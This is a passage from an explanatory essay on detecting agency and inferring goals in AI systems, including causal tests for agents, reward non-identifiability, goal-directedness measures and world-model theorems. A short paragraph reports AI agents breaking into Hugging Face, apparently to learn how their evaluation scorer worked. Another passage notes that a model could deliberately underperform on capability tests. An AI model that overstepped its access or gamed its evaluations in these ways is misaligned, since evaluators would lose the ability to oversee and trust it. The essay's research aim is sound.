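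The ordinary causal graph is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's decision, X is its final position and U is its utility (1 if it gets the cheese, 0 if not). Kenton and colleagues give each of these a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variable before it. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, that of X is the chance of slipping, and that of U is the chance that the cheese is on each side. An experimenter can then intervene on one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

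1. The experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.3, so the mouse switches to going left. Its decision rule has responded to the mechanism of U, and the experimenter draws an arrow from that mechanism to the mechanism of D.
2. The cheese goes back to the right, and the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side 75 per cent of the time. The mouse now sets off to the left in order to slip to the right. This gives an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.
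3. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
4. The same check on U has nothing to disconnect, because nothing in the graph depends on U, so the mouse's response to the cheese's location remains. It disappears if the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position. The mouse was therefore responding because of what its choice could achieve.

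The procedure calls an arrow terminal if it passes both checks in step 4. A terminal arrow leads from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, so the procedure identifies U as the mouse's utility and D as its decision. Moving the cheese doesn't change how a ball rolls down a slope, so in that case no arrow appears and the procedure finds no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds exactly the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which is a strong assumption for a trained network. Another is that the experimenter can impose any relationship between the variables. A third fails if two agents share a utility, as a person and a robot assistant might, in which case the procedure merges them into one agent.

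### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat switches on the heater when a room is cold. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it will keep the air conditioner running as the room gets colder, so it fails the adaptation test. Its designer would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

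They conclude the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Once its weights are fixed, such a policy can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so the agent is the whole training process. This is awkward for premise 1, because developers want to know the trained policy's goal. Suppose someone applied the test to the CoinRun agent together with its training. Moving the coin during training changes the resulting policy, so the test would identify the coin as the utility. Yet the policy produced by the original training ran past the coin. A creation process and its product can be directed towards different things, and here the test identifies the goal of the process.

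| System | Intentional stance | Agents and devices | Adaptation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Fails | Device | Fails |
| Thermostat | Passes, barely | Borderline | Fails alone, passes with its designer |
| Chess table | Passes | Agent | Fails alone, passes with whoever compiled it |
| E. coli | Passes in familiar surroundings | Borderline | A cell fails, its lineage may pass |
| Language model with tools | Passes | Agent, on tasks it does well | Passes for changes it can learn about as it works |

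E. coli swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards food. That rule is nearly as short as the thermostat's, so the second test is inconclusive. If an experimenter made the food poisonous, a cell with receptors for it would still swim towards it. Over many generations, selection might favour cells that stayed away, so evolution could play the part that the designer plays for the thermostat.

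The language model is harder to classify. Its weights are as fixed as those of any other trained policy, but *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that such models still adjust their responses to the conversation. If a user explains that the "archive" command now deletes files, a capable model will stop using it to store them. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when somebody tells them about such a change, and by that standard the model is an agent too. But one could also say that the model hasn't adapted, because it is computing the same function as before and the user's message is just another input.

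### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. Agency is usually thought to require four properties, and they claim that an observer can establish each one only after making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the person or with the world the person is exploring.
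- **Source of action.** An agent's actions originate in the agent. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls over because a wrecking ball hits it. What counts as the source depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
- **Normativity.** An agent has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal "set the room to 20°C", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals, the observer needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.
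- **Adaptivity.** An agent changes what it does in response to what happens. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation if any change of output counts. It also gives the same output whenever the input is the same, so on another view it never adapts.

Kenton and colleagues give an example of the second choice. In actor-critic training, a detailed causal graph contains two agents, an actor that tries to follow the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict the reward accurately. A graph with fewer variables contains one agent that tries to get the reward. They consider both graphs accurate. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the related problem that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included.

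*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even a researcher who looks inside a network for its goal has to assume something about what its internal states mean. It also argues that internal and behavioural tests can't easily distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as "cheese" from "cheese in the corner". *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

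Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and give neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their examples show that an observer has to choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good.

### Where the agent ends

One formal way to draw a system's boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside of the system independent of the outside once their values are known. For an animal, these might be the states of its senses and muscles. But any group of variables in a causal graph has a Markov blanket, including those that describe a stone, a mouse's liver or a colony of mice, so the definition doesn't determine which system to choose.

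Agency also requires more than a boundary. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) distinguishes "agenthood", a stable division between inside and outside with well-defined actions, from "agency", which requires that different actions lead to different futures outside the system. A system with only one possible action may appear active, but it has no control over those futures.

Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency gives another reason to question the boundary between agent and environment. In Hutter's AIXI, the agent is separate from its environment by assumption, and only actions and observations pass between them. A real mouse is part of the maze's world and smaller than that world, so its world model can't include every detail. Something in the maze can also damage the mouse's memory, or the mouse might alter itself. The same issue arises for a language model that keeps notes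 in a file. If the file is part of the agent, someone who edits it changes the agent's memory; otherwise, they change the agent's surroundings, and the agent may be mistaken about them.

### How much of premise 1 survives

A measurement can depend on a frame and still be useful for prediction. A car's speed relative to the road differs from its speed relative to another car, but drivers still use speed to avoid collisions. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing frames, in the spirit of Dennett. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett compares an Earthling who predicts events from people's beliefs and desires with a Martian who traces their physical paths. The Earthling's success would seem miraculous to anyone without the intentional stance, because the pattern holds through disturbances that alter every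 path.

Language models provide some evidence for this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a given task, so the measure is explicitly relative. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says this measure is distinct from performance and generalises across tasks.

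For the mouse and the ball, the frame treats the body as the boundary, the direction of movement as the action, and the cheese and the corner as the possible goals. The frame also allows the experimenter to move the cheese and let the system learn where it is. Anyone who accepts this frame can check that the mouse then changes its route and the ball doesn't. Premise 1 therefore holds relative to a frame, and this version serves the premise's original purpose. But the tests don't provide a single list of the world's agents that holds in every frame.

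A claim such as "the system wants cheese" is therefore incomplete until somebody states the boundary, the variables, the goals under consideration and the changes the system should be able to adapt to. Two auditors who choose different frames could disagree about whether a frozen policy or a language model with a notes file is an agent, without either being wrong. Physicists can convert measurements from one reference frame to another, but auditors can't do the same for agency as long as its frames have no mathematical definition. They can still agree on a frame before the test and judge it by how well it predicts behaviour in untried situations. A frame chosen after the test could attribute a goal to any system, even the broken thermostat.

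## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Two auditors who have agreed on a frame still have to identify the goal. Premise 2 requires them to tell a cheese-seeking mouse from a corner-seeking one before anyone moves the cheese, and the most obvious evidence is the mouse's behaviour. Observing behaviour doesn't require access to a network's weights, and the same methods apply to animals, people and AI systems. But any policy is compatible with many goals, and choosing among them requires assumptions that the observations don't supply.

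### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose the mouse turns left, spins round twice and stops. Now take a utility function over whole histories that is 1 if the mouse turns left, spins round twice and stops, and 0 otherwise. The mouse has maximised it perfectly. The same trick works for any policy π that picks one action in each situation:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise

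The AI-safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that the policy is then optimal whatever the agent believes about the world. This makes the claim "the mouse is maximising some utility function" trivial. The function u only restates the policy, so an observer would have to know the policy already to write u down.

A goal therefore has to meet some further condition before it can explain anything. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions two such conditions. An observer can restrict what the goal may be about, for example by allowing goals about where the cheese ends up but not about the mouse's own movements, or penalise goals that take a long time to describe. Each condition has led to a measure of how goal-directed a policy is. The older approach was to assume that the agent is rational and look for what it maximises.

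### Many rewards for one policy

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse by looking for a reward that a given policy would maximise. The inferred reward is a hypothesis about what the agent values, and it need not match any reward that a trainer gave it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) says that inferring a reward is attractive because a reward is usually much shorter than a policy and carries over better to new environments. For example, the goal "get home without hitting anything" still applies on a new road, where a record of the driver's steering would be useless.

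Even a perfectly rational agent does not reveal a unique reward. Rewards, like utilities, have an arbitrary zero and scale, but this is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same. A change called potential shaping also leaves the agent's choices alone, but it can make the reward look completely different. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s and replaces the reward for a step from s to s′ with

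R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait.

Suppose the mouse is in a corridor with three squares: the start, the middle and the cheese, where the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The potential is 1 in the middle and 0 on the other squares.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
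|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 |
| Middle to cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −0.1 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −1 |

Walking straight to the cheese is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 under the shaped one. A mouse with the shaped reward would behave exactly like a cheese-seeker, although an observer who inferred that reward might conclude that the mouse values the middle of the corridor and not the cheese. The potential that the mouse gains by entering a square cancels against the potential it loses by leaving, so over a whole journey only −Φ(start) remains. Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so the best policy does not change.

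In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to a reward make no difference to various kinds of data, including optimal behaviour, noisy behaviour and comparisons between possible courses of action. Such data can only narrow the reward down to a set. Whether that is enough depends on what the observer wants to use the reward for. The original and shaped rewards for the corridor lead to the same route, so an assistant can use either one to plan for the mouse. But if the data come only from mazes with the cheese in the corner, the set will also include a reward for reaching the corner, and an assistant that acted on it would fail once the cheese was somewhere else.

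The obvious remedy is to watch the agent in more mazes. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity, up to rescaling and added constants, by seeing the optimal policy in a class of environments that covers every possible way for actions to lead from one state to another. The result requires rewards of a restricted form, such as one number per square, because potential shaping cancels out in every maze. It also requires an agent that behaves optimally throughout and keeps the same reward. No real agent behaves optimally throughout, and without that condition, more observation may not help at all.

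### The mouse that hates cheese

People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and how they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent how an agent pursues what it wants as a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's policy π must find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. At least three such pairs fit the behaviour of a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

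| Planner | Reward for cheese | What would help the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the action with the highest reward | +1 | Bringing cheese |
| Anti-rational: chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 | Taking the cheese away |
| Hard-wired: goes to the cheese whatever the reward is | 0 | Nothing makes a difference |

Every reward function R is compatible with the agent's policy π, because a hard-wired planner could ignore R and return π. Observing a mouse in more mazes would not show whether it likes cheese, since a mouse that hates cheese but is anti-rational, meaning it acts to minimise its reward, would also head for the cheese in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of data.

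Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. To apply it here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the hard-wired pair is always close to the simplest. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the mouse's behaviour needs a program of 1,000 bits. Applying this pair's planner to its reward gives the mouse's policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more bits, say 1,010 in all. Adding the instruction "do this whatever the reward is" produces the hard-wired pair at perhaps 1,020 bits, only 20 more than the simplest pair.

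The cheese-hating mouse survives for a different reason. To get from the rational pair to the anti-rational one, a program has to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise where it used to maximise. Both are short instructions, and the same two changes lead back again. The lengths therefore differ by only a few bits, and which pair is shorter may depend on the programming language. (One can design a language in which any chosen pair has a one-bit name, so the proofs apply to languages that can express such basic operations briefly.)

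For people, the correct pair may be much longer than the degenerate ones. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduces the behaviour does not have to separate the bias from the preference. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that the correct pair is longer, but they state this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair.

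They also show how much an assistant can lose by not knowing which reward is correct. Suppose the assistant can bring cheese or take it away. The right choice is worth 1 to the mouse and the wrong one −1, so the regret from a mistake is 2. If the assistant brings cheese with probability q, its expected regret is 2 − 2q for a mouse that loves cheese and 2q for one that hates it. The larger of these is at least 1, and equals 1 when q = 1/2. This fits a general theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work, which states that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

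People assume that an animal that reliably gets something probably wants it, so nobody would seriously suggest that the mouse hates cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, but they cannot have learnt them purely by observation. The assumption is safe enough for the mouse, but less so for a gambler who loses money every week or a language model that fails a test. The model may lack the ability or may not be trying, and its developers would respond differently in each case.

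### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues ask the more modest question of how much a possible goal helps an observer predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, develops Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is justified by its usefulness for prediction. It excludes the trivial utility function by allowing the observer to define goals only over outcomes.

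In their running example, cheese appears on the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees it and moves towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The observer first needs to know how a mouse with this goal would behave if it were not perfectly competent. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, since this adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the success rate. Here such a policy moves towards the cheese with probability

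π_β(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β grows, the mouse gets the cheese more and more reliably. The goal-directedness of the actual policy is

max over β of E[ln π_β(D) − ln ½]

where D is the mouse's choice and E is the average over what the mouse really does. The formula compares the best prediction that the goal can offer with the prediction of someone who expects a coin toss.

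For a mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.9, the best prediction also gives it a probability of 0.9, which means β = ln 3. The score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37 nats

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Goal-directedness in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The score also measures evidence. If the 0.9 mouse makes 20 choices and gets 18 right, this record is about 1,600 times as probable for a mouse seeking cheese at that level of skill as for one choosing at random. Longer tasks can therefore produce higher scores, up to ln 2 for each choice between two actions.

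The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half because β can be negative. A mouse that avoids cheese 90 per cent of the time is just as predictable from the cheese's position as one that seeks it 90 per cent of the time, so the two get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since neither record is likely to be an accident, but they add that one could give a minus sign to any policy that does worse than chance. Adding the sign would require a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, namely that agents do better than chance at getting what they want. Without the sign, the measure can show that the mouse's behaviour is related to cheese, but not whether the mouse wants to reach the cheese or avoid it.

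Doubling the utility function doesn't change a system's score on this measure, and the score is always 0 for an outcome the system can't affect. When the observer doesn't know the goal, the score is the highest that any utility function in some chosen family achieves. To find it, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a small neural network and adjust it together with β. The search may stop at a function that isn't the best one, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

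One test of this measure used a four-by-ten grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal near a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. Making the agent choose more of its actions at random lowered its score towards 0, as it should. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier. An optimal agent's score for the true reward then fell, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was actually maximising.

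A similar problem arises with means and ends. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner, so that once an observer knows where the mouse finished, its earlier choices give no further information about whether it got the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese. This helps with detecting long-term goals, because an agent with a goal for next week will already show signs of it in how it tries to influence tomorrow. But it also means that the score cannot distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner in mazes where they behave alike. The agent that ran past the coin would have scored just as highly for the wall as for the coin during training, when the two were always together.

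MacDermott and colleagues say that the measure describes how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the observer tested, and that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when the situation changes. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer chooses. If they include the system's own actions, the measure becomes trivial again, because every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

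### Short goals and difficult policies

Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function. Her proposal compares the goal with the difficulty of achieving it. For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

g = min K(π′) − K(U) − B

The minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U. K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and B is the cost of describing the agent's beliefs. Choosing each bit of a program by coin toss produces a particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n, so a large first term means, roughly, that very few random policies would do as well as π. The policy's overall score is its highest g over all utility functions and sets of beliefs.

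The arithmetic is easier if we take the mouse's beliefs as given and choose each random turn by coin toss. Let p be the fraction of random policies that do at least as well as the mouse. The score is then log₂(1/p) − K(U). Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese by making the correct turn at each of 20 forks, and no other route leads there. One random policy in 2²⁰ does as well, so the first term is 20 bits. Suppose also that describing "reach the cheese" takes 8 bits.

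| Proposed goal | Bits for doing well | Bits to describe the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Make exactly these 20 turns | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Avoid the cheese | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Nothing matters | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The trivial utility function fails because it takes as many bits to write down as the policy does. "Avoid the cheese" fails because every policy does at least as well at avoiding cheese as a mouse that always gets it. "Nothing matters" fails because every policy does equally well. If the mouse had ended up in an arbitrary dead end, specifying which one would have taken about 20 bits, and the score would have been 0. So a goal scores well only if it takes far fewer bits to write down than the behaviour it explains.

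In Kosoy's own version, the random policies are random programs, which greatly affects the scores of simple agents. A mouse that can smell cheese needs only the rule "turn towards the smell", which is about as short as a description of the goal, so the mouse scores close to 0. With unlimited computing time, a strong chess player would also score low, because "examine every possible game and choose the best move" is a short program. In a reply to a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes the version with unlimited computation as only a toy model and says a more realistic one would take into account how much computation a program uses. Chess would then score highly, because its rules are short, but the short program would take far too long to run and the fast ones would be long.

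This answers much of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They look for the pair of planner and reward with the shortest total length, and the hard-wired planner does well by that standard. Kosoy measures how much shorter the goal is than the policy, so a hard-wired planner with no goal gains nothing. However, her formula can't represent a planner that minimises its reward, because it counts only doing well as evidence of wanting. That is again a normative assumption, though a plausible one, and of the simple kind that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. But it works best for agents that are good at getting what they want, and a smoker who keeps failing to quit would probably be counted as wanting to smoke.

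The measure also may not select a unique utility function. If the cheese is in the top right corner and "reach the top right corner" can also be described in 8 bits, the two goals tie. Another commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether one could change a utility function far from what the optimal policy does and leave that policy optimal. Kosoy agreed, gave the example of changing the utility only after an action that the policy never takes, and conceded that one of her conjectures was therefore false as stated. An auditor, however, often cares most about situations that the system has never been in.

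### Ability and belief

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it can do. Tom Everitt and colleagues accounted for this in their 2025 evaluation of the goal-directedness of language models. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they first estimated a model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculated the best behaviour those abilities would allow, and compared it with what the model did.

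For example, suppose separate tests show that a mouse can smell which side the cheese is on 80 per cent of the time. If it then finds the cheese in 65 per cent of trials, it has gained 15 percentage points over guessing, out of a possible 30, so it is using half of its ability. This mouse is trying harder than one with a perfect nose that finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The second mouse has a higher success rate, but it has gained only 20 of a possible 50 points, so it is using 40 per cent of its ability.

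This method separates lack of skill from lack of effort, one of the distinctions Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not make. To do so, it assumes that the system shows its full ability in the preliminary tests. A model that had a reason to do badly in those tests would seem less capable than it was, and its later effort would look closer to full than it was. The method also takes the goal as given and measures how hard the system pursues it, so a low score does not show what the system is doing with the rest of its ability.

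An agent's beliefs create another ambiguity. A mouse that goes left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or it may hate cheese and believe it is on the right. Levine says that without further assumptions one cannot, even in principle, recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two lead to the same behaviour.

Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its behaviour either. Suppose two mice both want cheese, and in every maze so far there has been a lit lamp above it. The first mouse believes that the keeper puts the cheese down and then lights the lamp above it, while the second believes that the keeper looks for a lit lamp and puts the cheese under it. Both have learnt to walk towards the light. An experimenter then lights a lamp by hand on the right, in full view of the mice, before the keeper has put down any cheese. The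 second mouse goes right, but the first has no reason to. An observer could not have worked out which mouse was which from their earlier behaviour.

Alexis Bellot and colleagues studied this limit in 2025, assuming that a world model guides the agent's behaviour. They asked what an observer who has seen the agent in some environments can conclude about its behaviour in others, and derived the tightest bounds possible from behavioural data alone. An observer can predict the agent safely without knowing exactly what it believes if the bounds are narrow, but needs a new test or some other kind of evidence if they are wide, as with the two mice and the lamp.

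### An empty maze and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument against behavioural measures consists of variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

If a maze contains no cheese, nothing a mouse does can get it any. Every policy is then equally good, and a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one searching as hard as it can. MacDermott and colleagues object that a definition based on optimal behaviour would therefore make every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. Their own measure gives all these mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in an empty maze, so it does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues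 acknowledge that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse in an empty maze still wants cheese, but an observer would have to add cheese to the maze to find that out.

Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the outcome includes only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the mouse scores 0, because its choice makes no difference. If the outcome also includes the route, the same mouse can get a positive score. The score therefore depends on how the observer describes the situation, which is another case of frame-dependence.

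The objection about granularity is harder to dismiss. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this particular piece, any cheese, the protein in it or just an end to its hunger. It might want cheese now but not later. Rajcic and Søgaard even ask whether a mouse that wanted to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it. They state the general problem as distinguishing a goal with n conditions from one with the same n conditions plus another. An experimenter can test any one of these differences, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece and seeing whether the mouse still comes. But the possible differences are endless, and in MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment the best-fitting goal was narrower than the real one, which shows that a goal can fit the behaviour well and still be wrong. An auditor can only hope to distinguish the versions of a goal that would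 lead to importantly different behaviour in use, and has to think of those versions first.

In the last variation, two mice are looking for the same cheese. Each can smell it and see what the other does. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on how the other chooses. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer who wants to infer the mice's goals must solve the same problem. The standard methods look for strategies that are best responses to each other, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

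Rajcic and Søgaard's example slightly exaggerates the difficulty, since the mice choose at the same moment and yet each sees the other's choice. If they took turns, the causal graph would have no cycle, although the second mouse would still need to understand the first one's strategy. Small games are also quite easy to solve. Still, measures designed for one agent in a passive environment are poorly suited to systems that negotiate, compete and imitate one another. Rajcic and Søgaard note that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent, since the model may just be inadequate. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents.

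The agents that attacked Hugging Face also exchanged messages as they worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, not to get the answer keys, although a break-in might have served either purpose. According to Levine, the investigators relied on readable transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the hack, so the evidence for this motive includes what the agents wrote as well as what they did.

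## Whether a capable agent must contain a world model and a goal

When behaviour doesn't reveal a system's goal, researchers can look inside the system. That helps only if it represents its goal or its world internally, and a mouse that gets through mazes by keeping its right paw on the wall may have neither a map nor any representation of cheese. What Wentworth calls a "selection theorem" would settle this in advance, by proving that any system that passes a filter, such as training or evolution, must have a certain internal structure. The web page *Defining agents* explains why this would be useful: detecting an agent would probably involve detecting where it represents its world model and its values, which would help researchers interpret the system and retarget it.

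The theorems proved so far are mostly about the world model, and they leave the goal almost untouched.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must, in some sense, be a model of it. Their regulator observes the system's state and responds to it. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they proved that the simplest of the best regulators is a "homomorphic image" of the system. In practice, it gives one fixed response to each state, though several states may share a response. A thermostat that gives one response to all temperatures below 20°C and another to all those above it would count as a model of the room.

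Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator's response could be the same in every state. If one valve setting is best in all weather, a valve stuck at that setting is a good regulator and, by Conant and Ashby's definition, also a model of the weather.

Wentworth proposed a fix in 2021. His regulator gets some evidence about the system, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which of many goals it has to serve. Suppose the mouse glimpses through a door and learns that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.7. If its only task will be to find the cheese, it can remember "left" and forget the number. But suppose it will later learn that cheese on the left is worth a and cheese on the right is worth b. It should then go left when 0.7a is greater than 0.3b, that is, when b is less than about 2.33a. To choose well for every a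 and b, the mouse has to remember the probability, and an observer can work out that probability from the ratio of b to a at which the mouse switches sides.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, took a different approach because artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This holds even if the agent is regulating its own internal state. Unlike the original theorem, theirs covers agents that sense only part of their surroundings. But as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* points out, the model is now an observer's interpretation, not something intrinsic to the agent. The theorem gives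 Dennett's intentional stance a firmer basis, but it doesn't specify anything for a researcher with access to the weights to look for.

### Two treatments and a switch

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep doing well when the world changes. They describe the world by a causal graph, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. The agent knows which intervention occurred but must decide without practice in the changed world. They prove that if an agent chooses optimally after every local intervention, and after every random mixture of them, its choices determine the entire causal graph upstream of its utility and all the probabilities.

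The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments for patients whose ankles may be swollen. Treatment A is worth 1 if there is swelling and 0 if not, and treatment B is the reverse. An observer knows these utilities and can see the doctor's choices, but doesn't know the probability p that a salty diet leads to swelling.

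1. The observer puts a patient on a salty diet and tells the doctor. Treatment A is now worth p and treatment B is worth 1 − p. The doctor chooses A, so p must be at least one half.
2. The observer looks for an intervention that makes the doctor choose B. A drug that always removes the swelling will do, since A is then worth 0 and B is worth 1.
3. The observer mixes the two. With probability q the patient gets the salty diet, and otherwise the drug. The doctor knows q but not which of them the patient got. Treatment A is worth qp, and treatment B is worth q(1 − p) + (1 − q), which equals 1 − qp.
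4. The observer raises q from 0 and notes where the doctor switches from B to A. At that point the treatments are equally good:

qp = 1 − qp, so p = 1/(2q)

If the doctor switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8, so the observer has learnt how often salt leads to swelling without examining any patients.

The same method works for a salt-free diet, this time mixed with a drug that always causes swelling. If the doctor switches at q = 0.714, the probability of swelling without salt is 0.3. With salt it is 0.8, so salt affects swelling. Because a causal graph has no loops, swelling can't also affect salt. The observer can then leave the diet alone and use a third switch to find the overall rate of swelling. If that is 0.55, half of the patients must normally eat a salty diet, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The general proof proceeds in this way. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world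 model* explains the intuition similarly. The agent must know how the direct causes of its utility affect that utility, then how their own causes affect them, and so on.

If the doctor can fall short of the best choice by up to 0.05, the switch may come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer's estimate of p may be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret for small regret, and that weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. They also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility over the same variables.

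The two mice disagreed about whether the lamp follows the cheese or the cheese follows the lamp. The theorem also implies that a mouse would have to know which of the two was right to do well both when an experimenter lit the lamps and when an experimenter placed the cheese.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments because it fails in some finely balanced ones. For example, if a variable affects only the spread of the utility and never its average, the best decision doesn't depend on that variable, so the agent can ignore it.

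### Bets on an icy floor

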